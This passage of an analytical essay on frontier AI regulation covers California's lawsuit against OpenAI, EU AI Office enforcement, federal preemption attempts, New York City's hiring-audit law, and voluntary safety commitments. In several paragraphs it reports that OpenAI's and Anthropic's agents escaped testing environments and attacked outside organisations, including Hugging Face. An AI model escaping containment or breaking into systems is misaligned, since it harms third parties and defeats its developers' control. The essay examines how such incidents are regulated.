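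If those figures are right, a legal investigation revealed more about OpenAI's failures than its promises of openness had. But the subpoena also had limits. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering mostly with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents.

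The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But Bonta argues that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming to run its tests under strict control. That makes this suit closer to a case about broken safety promises than the earlier state suits over ChatGPT were. The older laws probably also suited Bonta's purpose better, because he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

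The civil penalties could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, but it could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but other laboratories' failures would not make OpenAI's public statements accurate.

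### The European Commission's first test

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to correct problems and fine them. Before that, it depended on their cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said that developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models, according to Pisonero Hernández.

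OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. A company that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined for that alone.

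Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may find that the Act does not cover the incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape a testing environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers think the incidents therefore fall outside the Act.

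There are two possible replies, and the stronger one concerns risk assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If a developer must assess and reduce the severe risks of the models it sells, the Commission can ask whether its way of testing them was itself dangerous. This argument is easier to make about a model on sale than about an experimental one that never reached customers. The weaker reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. However, "testing in real-world conditions" normally refers to a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside.

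If the companies win this argument, European law would miss some of the most dangerous work, just as California's reporting rule did. The White House accord of September 2026 would then go further on paper than either law, because its signatories promised to monitor models during training and keep them from breaking into computer systems, but it has no penalty for signatories that fail to do so.

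The AI Office also has few staff to carry out investigations. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which scored the companies' safety frameworks, wants the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models and to act early, because she says the first three to six months will probably "set the tone for years".

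A large fine would also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million penalty against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission can penalize OpenAI much more severely than California can under SB 53, but it may be more reluctant to do so.

### Attempts to override state law

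Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, or forbid states to regulate frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, some members of Congress tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out.

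Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's complaint about "50 discordant State" standards. The order cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI was defending its compliance with it. New York copied much of California's law, which makes the complaint about discordant standards less convincing for frontier developers.

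*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Until Congress acts, the main American rules written specifically for frontier developers will come from the states.

### A binding law that few employers visibly followed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job candidates to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

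Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such a tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters make the real decisions, and so publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

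The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group at more than 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may really have selected groups at similar rates, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong incentive to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing anything.

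Enforcement did little to resolve these doubts. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

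Relying on complaints was a poor choice here because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. Complaints would also be a poor way to learn that an AI laboratory's agents had escaped during a test, if the escape left no obvious victim. A regulator has to look for such failures itself or require companies to report them.

The frontier laws avoid some of New York City's mistakes. A developer's revenue and computing power use are harder to reinterpret than a hiring tool's influence, and there are few enough large developers for a small office to watch all of them. But a frontier developer still sets its own danger thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and in those decisions it has at least as much discretion as a New York City employer.

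### Have companies published more since the laws took effect?

No study seems to have scored the same companies in the same way before and after SB 53 took effect. The surveys of the White House commitments, published frameworks and company transparency all used evidence from 2025 or earlier. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index came later, but it measures much more than what the law requires.

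Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and explicitly to comply with it, so the law very probably caused that publication. OpenAI also wrote its new framework to meet legal requirements. Its four risk categories match the four dangers that signatories of the EU Code must always assess, which suggests that European rules influenced it as well. Both companies already had public frameworks, though, so the new documents are weak evidence that either company changed how it tests models. OpenAI's missing tiers show that a company may not follow even a legally required framework.

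The effect should be clearer among companies that had published nothing, but the largest of these are mostly outside California's jurisdiction or below its revenue threshold. Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the company still had not published a framework. It may have given one only to the AI Office, since the Code does not always require publication. A disclosure score would then show no improvement even if the regulator knew far more than before.

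### Did voluntary promises prepare these laws or delay them?

Supporters of soft law argue that it lets companies try out a rule before legislators adopt it. California's SB 53 is unusually direct evidence for this, because legislators named the voluntary practice they were building on. In the findings at the start of the act, they noted that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They therefore made publishing the frameworks compulsory.

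The existing frameworks also made the bill easier for some companies to accept. The California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, alongside labour and safety groups. Anthropic had published a framework in 2023, so the law would mainly require its competitors to do what it already did. Technology trade groups mostly opposed the bill or wanted changes.

Critics say companies make voluntary promises in order to delay regulation. One of the clearer examples comes from August 2025, when California was considering SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. That would have let a company meet a state duty by joining a voluntary arrangement. The final law contains a much smaller concession that lets the state accept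 compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

Congress's record fits the critics' view that voluntary commitments delay regulation, but does not prove it. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such regulation. But it has also failed for much longer to pass a general privacy law, though no comparable pledges were in place. Nobody knows whether Congress would have regulated frontier AI without the companies' commitments.

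The history of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also suggests that voluntary commitments did not simply delay legislation. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. He objected mainly that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them, not that company promises had made it unnecessary. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report.

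The evidence that soft law helped prepare these statutes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it delayed them. But it helped prepare the requirements that companies already accepted, such as publishing a framework and describing tests. Stricter duties were less successful. SB 1047 was vetoed, New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, and SB 53 lets each developer decide whether to commit to ever halting development or deployment. Voluntary practices can show legislators that a rule is workable, but they can also limit what legislators are willing to require.
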